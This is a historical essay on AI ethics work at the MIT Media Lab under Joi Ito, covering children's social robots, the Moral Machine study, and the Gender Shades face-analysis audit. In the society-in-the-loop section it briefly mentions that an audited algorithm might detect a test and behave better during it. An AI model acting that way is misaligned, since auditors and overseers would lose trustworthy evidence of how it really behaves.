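# AI ethics research at the MIT Media Lab under Joi Ito, 2011–2019

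## The Media Lab under Ito, and Cynthia Breazeal's social robots

The MIT Media Lab is a research laboratory and graduate school at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Nicholas Negroponte, an architecture professor, and Jerome Wiesner, a former president of MIT, founded it in 1985 to explore how people and machines interact. Joichi "Joi" Ito, a Japanese internet entrepreneur, directed it from September 2011 to September 2019, when he resigned over the lab's financial ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In those eight years the lab became known for its work on AI ethics, the study of how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence and who should be held responsible for the harm it causes.

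Most of that reputation comes from the work of three people. Cynthia Breazeal built robots that children talk to and learn from. Iyad Rahwan asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student, measured how often commercial face-analysis software misclassified women with darker skin. Ito ran the lab, raised money for it and talked about AI to foundations and to a president, but he did none of this research. Judging his part therefore depends first on what a director of the Media Lab could do.

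### How the lab worked

Ito was an odd candidate for a university post. MIT News reported when it announced his appointment that he had helped set up Japan's first commercial internet provider, invested early in Flickr and Twitter, and led Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes free licences for sharing creative work. He had also dropped out of college twice. Negroponte told Zoë Corbyn that the lab had deliberately hired a man without a degree because it had become too "academic". In *The new new thing*, Corbyn (2011) also quoted a British visitor who found the lab's work "gee-whiz" and rather superficial. Breazeal was already on the faculty and sat on the committee that chose Ito.

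The lab consisted of about 25 research groups, each with half a dozen students and a faculty member who led the group and chose its projects. Most of the money came from member companies, which paid a yearly fee for early access to the work and the right to use the lab's inventions without paying royalties. The lab pooled these fees, so no company could commission a particular project.

Accounts of the Media Lab's budget and industry's share of it differ. Corbyn put the annual budget at roughly $30 million in 2011, while Xconomy's *Joi Ito Will Put MIT Media Lab Back on World Stage* (2011) put it at about $35 million. Industry supplied slightly more than 60 percent according to Corbyn, but some 85 percent according to MIT Technology Review's *Connection Central* (2012). One year's growth does not easily explain that gap, but government bodies also paid fees, and the two sources may have counted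 these fees differently. The budget had grown to more than $60 million by October 2016, according to a Media Lab fact sheet for companies, and to $75 million by 2018, when the lab had 90 member companies.

Ito contributed a good deal to that growth. His doctoral dissertation, *The Practice of Change* (2018), describes how he raised the basic fee from $200,000 to $250,000 a year, its first rise in fifteen years. He handled the announcement badly and lost a significant number of members, then replaced them with firms he thought were more enthusiastic. He also found a hidden liability of millions of dollars in the accounts. Because nobody could trace it, he and MIT's finance office agreed to start again from zero.

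Ito had much less control over the research itself. He divided the pooled money among the groups, which then spent it almost as they liked. "No one asks me as director for permission to do a project," he wrote. The psychologist Howard Gardner, a friend of the lab, described it similarly in The Real World of College's *How Institutions Survive and Sometimes Thrive* (2019), saying that every group stood "on its own bottom" and could also seek outside grants. New positions depended on how much money Ito and the faculty could raise. He did have a free hand in the lab's administration. After several years of slow progress, he hired a director of diversity, and the share of women among incoming students rose from about a fifth to nearly half. Racial diversity, by his own account, improved only slightly.

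Member companies could not dictate how a research group used their pooled funds, and Ito told CBS News' *Making ideas into reality at MIT's 'Future Factory'* that he had "fired" companies for pressing the lab to deliver products. But a company could support projects that especially interested it by giving them extra money. Ito wrote that the average member spent well over $300,000 a year when these contributions were included.

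A director in this position can back a project in four ways:

- *Place*: a post, a studentship or a home in the lab.
- *Money*: a share of the pooled fees, or funds he has raised for the purpose.
- *Introductions*: putting researchers in touch with funders and officials.
- *Publicity*: talks, columns and interviews that bring the work to people who would not have met it.

Every group at the Media Lab had a place and a share of the common funds, whatever Ito thought of its work, so an introduction or a special grant is better evidence of what he chose to help.

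### Extended intelligence

AI ethics was hardly visible at the lab when Ito arrived. The press profiles of 2011 and 2012 focus on prosthetic feet, robotic opera and a 3-D printer for food. Ito told MIT Technology Review that the lab lacked a "grand challenge", a large common aim that would help it explain itself to funders and the world. By 2016 he was describing AI as something like a grand challenge, though he disliked the name "AI".

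Ito preferred the term "extended intelligence." In a February 2016 essay, which he later reworked for his dissertation, he and his colleague Kevin Slavin described an old split in computing. In 1963 John McCarthy started a laboratory at Stanford to build a thinking machine, and Douglas Engelbart started another that would use computers to make small groups of scientists and engineers more capable. Ito and Slavin sided with Engelbart and went further, arguing that intelligence has always been spread across networks of people and their tools, and that a new AI system is one more part of such a network. On this view, one should ask how a machine changes the group that adopts it, rather than whether machines will overtake humans.

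Extended intelligence is an attractive but loose idea. Ito and Slavin's main example was chess, where they said that teams of people and computers beat both the strongest players and the strongest programs. That held for some tournaments in the 2000s, but programs have since become so good that a human partner adds little. Much of the essay lists work already under way in more than a dozen groups, from brain probes to opera, including Breazeal's "sociable robots". Extended intelligence gave these projects a common label, but there is little sign that it started any of them.

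Its practical side was the human-in-the-loop, a design in which a person trains, supervises or can correct an automated system. Engineers usually choose the data for a learning program, adjust it and try it on the world afterwards. Ito wanted the professionals who would use the system to help train it. (Rahwan stretched the idea to whole societies and called the result society-in-the-loop.)

The person in the loop can have a lot of control or very little. In a talk recorded in the National Academies' *The Ethics of Automation*, Ito described three ways to operate a military drone. The operator may steer it directly. Under "management by consent", the machine makes a decision and waits for approval. Under "management by exemption", it starts to act and the operator has to step in to stop it. Ito saw a problem with the last arrangement, and with self-driving cars that work the same way. Nobody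 can watch a dull road closely for hours without driving, but the person supposedly supervising is blamed if the car crashes. A doctor who wrongly overrules a machine's diagnosis faces similar blame. A human in the loop therefore protects people only if that human has the time, information and standing to overrule the machine.

In the same talk, Ito discussed algorithmic bias, in which a computer system gives systematically worse results for some groups of people than for others. He cited analyses that had found bias against dark-skinned people in the scores courts use when deciding on bail, sentencing and parole. He said the data and the method of calculation can both be at fault, so fixing only one may not be enough.

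Ito reached his largest audience for these views through the White House. President Barack Obama guest-edited the November 2016 issue of *Wired* and chose Ito for a conversation about AI. According to MIT News, the two men and the magazine's editor discussed self-driving cars, cybersecurity, the lack of diversity in technology and the decline of public money for basic research. Ito said that most of the billion-dollar AI laboratories now belonged to business. He said afterwards that his main message had been that AI was no longer just a matter for computer scientists, and that the Media Lab's role was to be "connective tissue" between computer scientists and social scientists, lawyers and philosophers. MIT News is the university's own press office, and its article is predictably flattering. Still, it shows that Ito was offering a place for these people to meet more than any particular finding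 about AI.

He gave the idea its own institution in June 2018, when the lab and the standards arm of the engineers' association IEEE announced a Council on Extended Intelligence. The council was meant to ensure that AI systems benefit people and the planet and do not reinforce existing biases.

### Robots that children talk to

Cynthia Breazeal built Kismet, a robot head with movable eyebrows, ears and lips, as a doctoral student at MIT in the late 1990s. Her Personal Robots group was well established by the time Ito arrived.

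A social robot, unlike a robot vacuum cleaner, depends on how people respond to it. It looks at the person speaking, waits its turn, and responds to a smile or a change of tone with a movement or a tone of its own. People react to these signals without deciding to, small children most readily. This creates an ethical problem, because the signals that hold a child's attention also invite trust, and the child cannot judge whether the machine, or the company behind it, deserves that trust.

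One of the group's experiments shows how strong the signals are. In *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling* (2017), Jacqueline Kory Westlund, Breazeal and colleagues had a robot read a picture book to 45 preschoolers, with an average age of five, and ask them questions as it read. About half the children heard a lively voice, and the rest heard a flat one, like an old text-to-speech program. The robot's movements were the same for everyone. The children then took a vocabulary test and retold the story to a puppet, and 34 of them retold it again four to six weeks later. Those who had heard the lively voice looked more absorbed, kept closer to the robot's version in their own retelling, and told longer stories at the later session. Yet both sets of children said they liked the robot about equally and had learned about as much from it. An influence that doesn't show up in children's own reports is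 welcome in teaching, but less welcome if the robot's maker has something to sell.

Stefania Druga, Randi Williams, Breazeal and Mitchel Resnick looked at trust more directly in *"Hey Google is it OK if I eat you?"* (2017). Twenty-six children aged three to ten played with two smart speakers, a toy robot and a chatbot, then answered questions about each. Most of the children found the devices friendly and trustworthy, and the older ones tended to rate them as smarter than themselves. The researchers described the study as a first exploration, and with so few children and such short sessions, it cannot show how trust develops over months in a home.

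Children also tell robots things. Kory Westlund and Breazeal raised this problem in the title of a 2015 workshop paper, *Deception, Secrets, Children, and Robots: What's Acceptable?* A robot that acts pleased to see a child is pretending, and it may also be recording what the child says. Breazeal returned to the second point in January 2017, in MIT News' *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics*. She said AI could fit lessons to each learner and ought to reach people in poorer countries too, but it was "a kind of double-edged sword". The question was what a system should learn about its users for their benefit, and what it should do to protect their privacy. These aims conflict because a robot tutor teaches better if it remembers which words a child stumbles over, but to do that it must keep a record of the child.

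### Jibo

Breazeal brought these ideas to market with a home robot called Jibo. She founded a company to make it and opened a crowdfunding campaign in July 2014 that raised more than $3 million. Jibo was about a foot tall, with a swivelling body and a round screen for a face. It could recognise members of the household, turn towards whoever spoke, tell jokes and dance. Buyers had to wait until the autumn of 2017, by which time the price was $899. Amazon and Google were already selling much cheaper speakers that answered questions and played music.

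Jibo was marketed on the bond it would form with people. It needed a camera and microphones in the home to tell them apart, and much of what it did depended on the company's servers. Some people willingly let it record even more private moments. When CBS News filmed at the Media Lab in 2018, a student showed a system that used a Jibo at the bedside, intended to capture creative ideas that most people forget by morning. The robot spoke to people as they were falling asleep, steered their first dreams and recorded what they mumbled in reply.

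The company failed that same year and sold its assets. In March 2019 the robot told owners, in its usual cheerful voice, that its servers would soon be shut down and that it had enjoyed their time together. The message was written to sound like a friend's farewell, and several owners wrote that they felt something close to grief. They had grown fond of a robot whose abilities belonged to a business, and they had no say when the business closed, though nobody had misused their data or tricked them in any obvious way. Losing a smart speaker this way would cost its owner money, but a child who has said good night to Jibo for a year loses something like a companion.

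### Teaching children about AI

One way to address a child's misplaced trust in a machine is to teach the child how it works. The Personal Robots group began teaching AI to preschoolers around 2016, and in August 2019 Blakeley Payne, a graduate research assistant there, published a course for pupils aged roughly ten to fourteen. *An Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Curriculum for Middle School Students* (Payne, 2019) contains 94 pages of activities and teachers' guides, and most of the activities need no computer.

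The course teaches pupils to see an algorithm as an opinion. They write instructions for making the "best" peanut butter sandwich and find that they disagree about whether "best" means tastiest, healthiest or quickest to clean up after. They train a program to tell cats from dogs using far more pictures of cats, and see algorithmic bias when it does badly on dogs. Then they list everyone with a stake in YouTube, work out what each wants from it, and redesign the site. When Payne asked one class what YouTube's recommendations were for, a pupil replied, "To get us to see more ads," according to Quartz's *MIT developed a course to teach tweens about the ethics of AI*. Payne thought ethics had to be part of every lesson. If it is taught separately, she told the *Wall Street Journal* in remarks that MIT News reprinted, an AI system takes on "the authority of a mathematical equation".

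Hao, in *Kids are surrounded by AI. They should know how it works*, reported that the course started small, with 28 pupils in the summer pilot. A related programme that drew on Payne's work ran in six classrooms across three schools, according to the MIT Hong Kong Innovation Node's *Bringing artificial intelligence and MIT to middle school classrooms*. Williams, Ali and colleagues (2022), in *AI + Ethics Curricula for Middle School Youth*, described three further courses from the group, in which pupils make art, dance and train robots with AI and consider the ethical questions as they work. Since 2021 the teaching has been part of RAISE, an MIT-wide programme under Breazeal that also began a yearly Day of AI for schools.

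Ito's part in this work is hard to trace. Breazeal was already at the lab when he arrived. Her group shared in the pooled fees he handed out, but no published figure shows how much it received or that he favoured it. It is unclear who paid for Payne's curriculum, and there is no record of Ito introducing the group to a funder or an official. The best-documented help he gave was publicity, though there was little of it. He listed the group in his writing on extended intelligence, and the lab's fact sheet for companies named sociable robots among its main lines of research. His own article on robots, *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* (Ito, 2018), was about how religion and the history of slavery had shaped attitudes to them. The fund he helped launch in January 2017 came too late to have prompted Breazeal's interest in ethics, since MIT News reported that month that her group's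 work on the subject was already under way.

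## The Moral Machine and the idea of society-in-the-loop

Ito's help is easier to see in the case of Iyad Rahwan, who came to the lab while Ito was running it. Rahwan, a native of Aleppo, had taught at the Masdar Institute in Abu Dhabi, and by 2015 he was leading a research group at the Media Lab. It is unclear who chose him, but the appointment fits Ito's plans. Pattie Maes, a professor at the lab, told Xconomy in 2011 that before taking the job, Ito had wanted to know whether he could hire more people.

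Rahwan's group was called Scalable Cooperation. According to his staff biography, MIT Media Lab's *Iyad Rahwan*, he studied how technology can help very large numbers of people cooperate and pool their knowledge. In 2012 he led the winning team in a US State Department contest, using social media to find particular people in distant cities within 12 hours. He already knew how to get crowds of strangers to do a small task online, which the Moral Machine would depend on.

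### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

Rahwan's best-known early work at the lab was a study of driverless cars with Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff, two psychologists at other universities. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Science* in June 2016, reported six online surveys of 1,928 people in the United States. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and were not a representative sample of Americans. They earned 25 cents each.

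In the first survey, 76 percent of 182 people said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval fell to 23 percent when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

Far fewer people wanted to own such a car. In another survey, participants imagined riding with a relative and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, on a scale up to 100. The median rating was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths. The researchers called this a social dilemma because people would be safer overall if every car minimised deaths, but each buyer would rather have one that always protected its passengers.

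Governments often solve such problems with a law. But people said they were less likely to buy a driverless car if a law required it to minimise deaths, with a median likelihood of 21, compared with 59 without the law. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a law might cause more deaths than it prevented if it discouraged people from buying cars that were safer in every other way. This conclusion relies heavily on what people said in 2015 about a product they couldn't yet buy, and the researchers warned that opinion could change.

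### Society-in-the-loop

Ito blogged about the study on 23 June 2016, the day it came out. He said Rahwan was the first person he had heard use the term "society-in-the-loop" and credited him with many of the ideas in the post.

Ito started from the weakness of human-in-the-loop systems, in which the human supervisor, such as a judge setting bail, may wrongly overrule the machine or stop checking it. The alternative was to let the public train the machine, so that people would accept its decisions as a fair reflection of their various values, much as they accept the decisions of a government they feel they control. The public would also need ways to test and audit the machine, because nobody can tell what a trained model will do by reading it line by line.

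He also suggested that if people had enough say over how self-driving cars behave, the public or its government might accept responsibility for the damage they cause, which would relieve manufacturers of a legal problem. This is the weakest part of the post, because liability gives a manufacturer a strong reason to build a safe car, and a public vote on how the car should behave would not replace it. A reader asked in the comments how such a system would tell trolls from people with sincere opinions, and what it should do with sincere opinions that were racist or sexist, neither of which the post addressed.

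Rahwan published his own essay on Medium seven weeks later and expanded it into a paper. Rahwan (2017) summed up the idea in *Society-in-the-Loop* as human-in-the-loop plus a social contract. A pilot who watches over an autopilot is a human in the loop, and everyone on board wants to land safely. People disagree more about what a news feed or a fleet of driverless cars should do. Society must first settle how to trade one value against another, such as privacy against security, and then decide who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. Rahwan borrowed the term "social contract" from political philosophers, who use it for the agreement that makes a government's power legitimate. He wanted an equivalent for algorithms that govern important parts of people's lives.

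He saw three obstacles. Ethicists and lawyers can spot a moral problem but don't always describe it in a form that engineers can use. An algorithm's side effects on third parties are hard to measure. It is also hard to check whether a system keeps to the agreement. For this he proposed "algorithm auditors", who would judge a system by its behaviour, for instance by sending fake job applications to a hiring program to see whether it discriminates. He warned that a system might detect the test and behave better during it, as some cars have done in emissions tests.

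Ito introduced the phrase in his post to readers who were unlikely to read a paper on machine learning, and he credited it to Rahwan. Rahwan defined the idea and developed a theory of it in his essay, and he thanked Ito, among others, for conversations and comments that helped shape the essay.

### How the Moral Machine worked

The Moral Machine was a website where anyone could say whom a driverless car should spare. Rahwan, Bonnefon and Shariff thought of it in a bakery near MIT, about six months before their *Science* paper came out. Edmond Awad, a postdoctoral researcher in Rahwan's group, and Sohan Dsouza, a student there, built it. Awad and Dsouza recall in *Inside the Moral Machine* that they modelled it on online personality quizzes so that people would want to share it. It went live on the day of the *Science* paper and crashed half an hour later. That October it reached the front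 page of Reddit twice, and popular video streamers later filmed themselves playing it.

The site adapted the trolley problem, a philosophers' puzzle in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In its version, a car's brakes have failed, and the user chooses whether it should stay on course and kill one group of characters or swerve and kill another. MIT's Knight Science Journalism programme (KSJ) reported that Awad showed journalists a dilemma in which the car can kill one person crossing legally or swerve and kill two jaywalkers.

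*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, *Nature*, 2018) describes the method. Users saw 13 dilemmas per session. One was completely random. The other twelve covered six factors, with two dilemmas for each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The program randomly varied three more factors in every dilemma: which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from a cast of 20 that included a baby, a doctor, a criminal and a dog. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so users almost never saw the same one twice.

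The researchers measured the effect of each factor by comparing how often users spared characters with and without it. For age, they subtracted the probability that an old character survived from the probability that a young one did, which gave 0.49. Because one of the two groups always survives, this means that users saved the young in about 74.5% of dilemmas between young and old, and the old in about 25.5%. An effect of 0 would mean an even split, and an effect of 1 would mean that the young survived every time. The program set the other details at random, so their effects largely cancel out over millions of answers, and the remaining difference is due to age.

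This figure is an average, so it doesn't show how the split comes about. The effect would be about the same whether three-quarters of users always saved the young and the rest always saved the old, or every user saved the young three times out of four.

### What the answers showed

The *Nature* paper drew on 39.6 million decisions, in ten languages, by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman more often than any other characters. They had weak preferences for saving pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course.

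Some of these preferences conflict with official guidance. In 2017 a German ethics commission ruled that human life comes before animal life, and the public agreed. But the commission also ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age, while the public preferred to spare the young. Awad and colleagues did not say the commission was wrong, only that a government that follows it on age should be ready to explain why, because there will be an outcry the first time a car sacrifices a child.

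About 493,000 users also filled in a survey about themselves. Age, education, sex, income, politics and religion made little difference, and none of them reversed a preference. Nationality mattered more. The researchers compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters:

- *Western*: North America and much of Europe.
- *Eastern*: Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and others, where the preference for saving the young was much weaker.
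- *Southern*: Latin America, with France and some territories once under French rule, where users favoured the young, women and the fit more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly.

Users in countries with greater economic inequality also more strongly preferred to save high-status characters, and users in countries with weak legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers. These are correlations between countries, and the authors did not claim to know their causes.

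The main weakness of the data is that participants selected themselves. They were people with internet access who came across the site and wanted to play. Some countries supplied barely a hundred people and one supplied 448,125. Awad and colleagues admitted this and told policymakers not to treat the results as the final word. They also pointed out, in defence of the data, that the clusters resemble maps of cultural values that other researchers had drawn from conventional surveys. The resemblance makes it unlikely that the differences between countries are just noise, but it doesn't show that people who never visited the site, such as the old and the poor in many countries, would have answered the same way.

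### The critics

Users of the Moral Machine had to choose which group would die and could not ask the car to treat everyone alike. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how much this mattered with about 2,350 people in the United States and Britain. Half of them had to choose, and when the choice was between men and women, 87.7 percent saved the women. The other half could also say that the car should treat both groups equally, and 97.9 percent did. Bigman and Gray argued that if the site had made users choose between black and white people, the answers might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted racist cars.

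Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording of the options in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, published in the same issue of *Nature*. In the first two options, the car would "kill" one group, while the third mentioned only equal treatment, although it would kill people too. When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Support was still 92.6 percent for gender.

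The reply also contained unpublished data. After their 13 dilemmas, more than 585,000 users had adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should count, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most of the slider results matched the dilemma results, and users still wanted to save humans, larger groups, the young and people who crossed legally. For gender and fitness, where the dilemmas had shown only weak preferences, the most common answer was equal treatment. Users had favoured executives over homeless people in the dilemmas, but on the sliders they said social status should not count.

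Each slider started at the site's estimate of the user's preference, which may have influenced the answer, although the results were similar among users who had moved the slider. Bigman and Gray were therefore right about status, and the two sides nearly agree about gender and fitness but still disagree about age. About 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and the elderly equally, while the Moral Machine's users favoured children by both methods.

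Other critics thought the exercise was irrelevant because real cars rarely face such a choice. One machine-learning researcher remarked that the trolley problem "wasn't critical even for trolleys", and Reddit users asked why the car couldn't just stop. The *Nature* authors replied that nobody knows how rare these cases are, since a driver who dies in a crash can't report having faced a dilemma and one who survives may not have noticed it. They also argued that cars will constantly divide smaller risks among passengers, pedestrians and other drivers. The second argument is much stronger, since a car that gives a cyclist more room may have to move closer to a lorry. But the Moral Machine did not measure what people think about such risks. Its dilemmas all assumed that the car could identify everyone and predict exactly who would die, which the authors admitted was unrealistic.

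Another objection is that a poll can show what people prefer but not what is right. Awad and Dsouza said they had never meant the data to be used to program real cars or to replace moral philosophy, only to start a conversation. In his paper on society-in-the-loop, Rahwan had already quoted the journalist Walter Lippmann's warning that public opinion does not reason or investigate. He agreed that experts should handle technical questions, but thought they could not dictate a society's values.

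That is a reasonable position, though the project did not always keep to it. The *Nature* paper ended with the prospect of machines that "unerringly follow" the moral preferences a community agrees on. Rahwan's *Moral Machine* project page also lists a 2018 paper, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. The result on social status shows the danger of turning users' clicks directly into rules. A car programmed to follow those clicks would have discriminated against the poor in a way that the same users rejected when they could state their views. Ito's reader had raised this problem in 2016.

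### Putting the dilemmas to language models

Researchers have since given the same dilemmas to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, published in *PLOS ONE* in May 2025, bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models, most on at least 10,000 dilemmas. Many favoured the same choices as people, but much more strongly. GPT-4 chose to save humans over pets, and more lives over fewer, at least 95 times in 100, while people did so about 80 times. Updates could also reverse a model's preference. Early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers over pedestrians, and a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly.

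Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues translated the dilemmas into 107 languages for *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, which they presented at a conference in 2025. Only three of the 19 language models they tested came close to human preferences, and all three were from Meta's Llama 3 series. The models did no worse in languages with few speakers, but their answers varied with the language. One Llama model, for example, gave more weight to animals in Georgian and Filipino than in English.

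The largest of these studies, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026), compared 75 model versions. Larger models came closer to the human averages, but a model ten times the size was only about 21 percent closer. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially the smaller ones. Size explained only about half of the variation, and Takemoto had to use outside estimates for the size of commercial models. Nearly all the models dated from 2024 and 2025, so the results may not hold for the strongest models now in use.

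A model does not become more ethical by moving closer to the human averages. Those averages include the preference for high-status people that users rejected when they set the sliders, so a model that ignored status would score worse. The averages also combine the answers of people who disagree. If 80 people in 100 save the larger group, a model that always saves it looks extreme, even though it consistently does what most people would do.

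The models also had no option to treat both groups equally. Many refused to answer at first, so Jin and colleagues started the reply for them and had them complete a sentence about whom the car should save. Models chose between humans and animals more readily than between men and women. A refusal to choose by gender may come from safety training, but it is close to what nearly all of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted when equal treatment was an option.

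### Ito's part, and Rahwan's move to Berlin

Ito gave Rahwan's work three of the four kinds of backing. The lab gave Rahwan a place, and his group received its share of the pooled fees. More money came from the fund that Ito helped to launch in January 2017. Rahwan thanked the fund in his paper on society-in-the-loop, and he, Awad and two colleagues thanked it in *Nature*. The fund came too late to have started the Moral Machine, whose website had already been running for six months. For the *Science* study, Rahwan had thanked LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but there is no sign that Ito introduced them.

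Ito helped the project most clearly by publicising it. His post discussing the *Science* study and society-in-the-loop appeared on the day the Moral Machine website opened. The *Nature* paper later cited his *Wired* conversation with Obama for the president's view that society would need to agree on how self-driving cars should choose. Ito had no part in the research itself, and he is not among the people the paper credits with planning the study, building the site and analysing the answers.

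By March 2020 Rahwan also belonged to the Center for Humans and Machines at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. The Media Lab now lists him as a past member, and the Max Planck Institute presents the Moral Machine as an example of its own work.

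## Gender Shades and the Algorithmic Justice League

Joy Buolamwini had wanted to go to MIT since she was about nine, when she saw Cynthia Breazeal and the robot Kismet on television. But when she reached the Media Lab in 2015, she joined Ethan Zuckerman's Center for Civic Media, a research group that studied how technology was already affecting society. In her memoir, *Unmasking AI* (2023), Buolamwini calls the group "a curiosity" in a building where most people were inventing things for the future.

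### The white mask

That autumn she took a class in which students built devices inspired by science fiction. She made a mirror that could lay another person's face, such as Serena Williams's, over her own reflection. To make the image follow her as she moved, she added a webcam and free face-tracking software, but the software couldn't detect her face. It did detect a crude face she had drawn on her palm. She then held up a white mask left over from Halloween, and it detected that too.

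Joy Buolamwini had encountered this problem with face-detection software before. As a student at Georgia Tech, she had used her roommate's paler face to test a robot that played peekaboo. On a trip to Hong Kong, she found that a start-up's robot running the same software also had trouble detecting her face. Former students of Cynthia Breazeal had built both robots.

Buolamwini was slow to make this her subject because she had already spent a year on a thesis about teaching people to make mobile apps, and older students warned her that work on bias could hurt her career. Then in 2016 Georgetown University researchers reported that American police could search the faces of at least 117 million adults with software that nobody had audited for accuracy. Zuckerman had been urging her to be more direct about the politics of her work, though he at first suggested keeping this topic as an artistic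 side project.

He also found money for materials when she showed the mirror at a one-night exhibition at Boston's Museum of Fine Arts in autumn 2016. Her largest poster there carried the name "Algorithmic Justice League", which was then a name for one student's work. She presented the League in a TEDx talk that November, and the video has since been viewed more than a million times. By 2021 the League was an organisation with five full-time staff.

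The mask demonstration was memorable, but it compared only two people, so it could not show how often such software fails, or for whom. Some online commenters blamed the lighting. Buolamwini had anticipated this objection by filming a lighter-skinned colleague in the same light, and the software found the colleague's face at once.

### How the audit worked

Buolamwini tried her own photograph on several commercial face-analysis products. Some found no face, and the ones that did labelled her male. This raised the question of whether software that guesses a person's gender makes more mistakes on some skin types than on others. She could measure this by comparing each product's errors across groups in an algorithmic audit, an outside test like the one Rahwan described for hiring programs.

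Buolamwini worked on *Gender Shades* (2018) with Timnit Gebru, a computer-vision researcher who was finishing a doctorate at Stanford when they met and had joined Microsoft Research by the time they published. They began by checking two sets of photographs that researchers already used for testing. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of IJB-A, a US government set of 500 public figures, and 86.2 percent of Adience. IJB-A contained only about 22 darker-skinned women, too few for a reliable error rate.

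They therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament, published on government websites under permissive licences. To get enough women and a wide range of skin tones, they picked countries that ranked high for women in parliament, three in Africa (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three in northern Europe (Iceland, Finland and Sweden). The set was 44.6 percent women and 46.4 percent darker-skinned people.

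The researchers then labelled each face by gender and skin type. They used the words "male" and "female" because the products did, and assigned them based on names, titles and appearance. They classified skin using the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists designed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. It runs from type I, which burns easily, to type VI, the darkest. The researchers preferred it to race because racial categories differ between countries and cover many shades of skin. A dermatologist, Helen Raynham, made the final decision on each face's skin type. The researchers grouped types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker to reduce the effect of small labelling errors.

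In April and May 2017 the researchers tested the gender classifiers of IBM, Microsoft and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii. They included a Chinese product because earlier studies had found that face-recognition systems tend to do better on people from their developers' region. Buolamwini's code sent every portrait to each product and recorded the answer. The researchers then compared error rates for four subgroups, because separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people could hide a problem that mainly affected darker-skinned women.

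### What it found

All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. These are the percentages of faces that each one misclassified:

| Product | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

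In "Gender Shades," error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. Face++ made slightly fewer errors on darker-skinned men than on lighter-skinned men, so dark skin alone does not explain its errors.

IBM's product classified 87.9 percent of all the faces correctly, but its mistakes were concentrated among darker-skinned women, who were about a fifth of the people in the set and accounted for three-fifths of the roughly 154 mistakes. The product misclassified 94 of roughly 271 darker-skinned women, about 38 of the 318 darker-skinned men, 21 of the 296 lighter-skinned women and one of the 385 lighter-skinned men.

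The average also depends on who is in the test. Suppose IBM's product had the same error rate for each subgroup, but the photographs had the same mix of people as IJB-A: 4.4 percent darker-skinned women, 16.0 percent darker-skinned men, 20.2 percent lighter-skinned women and 59.4 percent lighter-skinned men. Its overall error would be:

(0.044 × 34.7) + (0.160 × 12.0) + (0.202 × 7.1) + (0.594 × 0.3) ≈ 5.1 percent

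The same product would then appear to be about 95 percent accurate, and would still misclassify more than a third of darker-skinned women.

Photo quality could have explained the gap in error rates, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, where the photos had a resolution comparable to Europe's and the members of parliament had the widest spread of skin types. Error rates for darker-skinned women there were between 23.8 and 36.0 percent, and Microsoft's product made no mistakes on anyone else. The South African sample included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, but the results make it unlikely that photo quality caused the whole gap.

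The audit could not identify the cause. None of the companies said what data they had trained their products on. Buolamwini and Gebru thought skin colour itself might matter less than the facial shapes or styles of dress and hair that go with it, if these were rare in the training data.

### Gender is not identity

The gender and skin-type labels were partly a matter of judgement. Buolamwini later wrote that she began to say "perceived gender" because she was guessing from photographs, titles and pronouns. The two gender categories also left out anyone who fits neither. Skin type was hard to judge near the middle of the scale, where a person's features and nationality influenced the choice. These borderline judgements are unlikely to have produced the main result, because the error rate was as high as 46.8 percent for women of type VI, far from the line between lighter and darker skin.

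The portraits also covered only six countries, none in Asia or the Americas. They were easy test images because people faced the camera in decent light, and the researchers expected more mistakes on everyday pictures.

The most important limit of Gender Shades is that it tested only how well software guesses a person's gender, not how well it identifies people. Phones use one-to-one matching, which checks whether a face belongs to the phone's owner. Police use one-to-many matching, which compares a face with a database and returns possible names. A false match in a police search can put an innocent person under suspicion. After one such match, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family and held him for about thirty hours.

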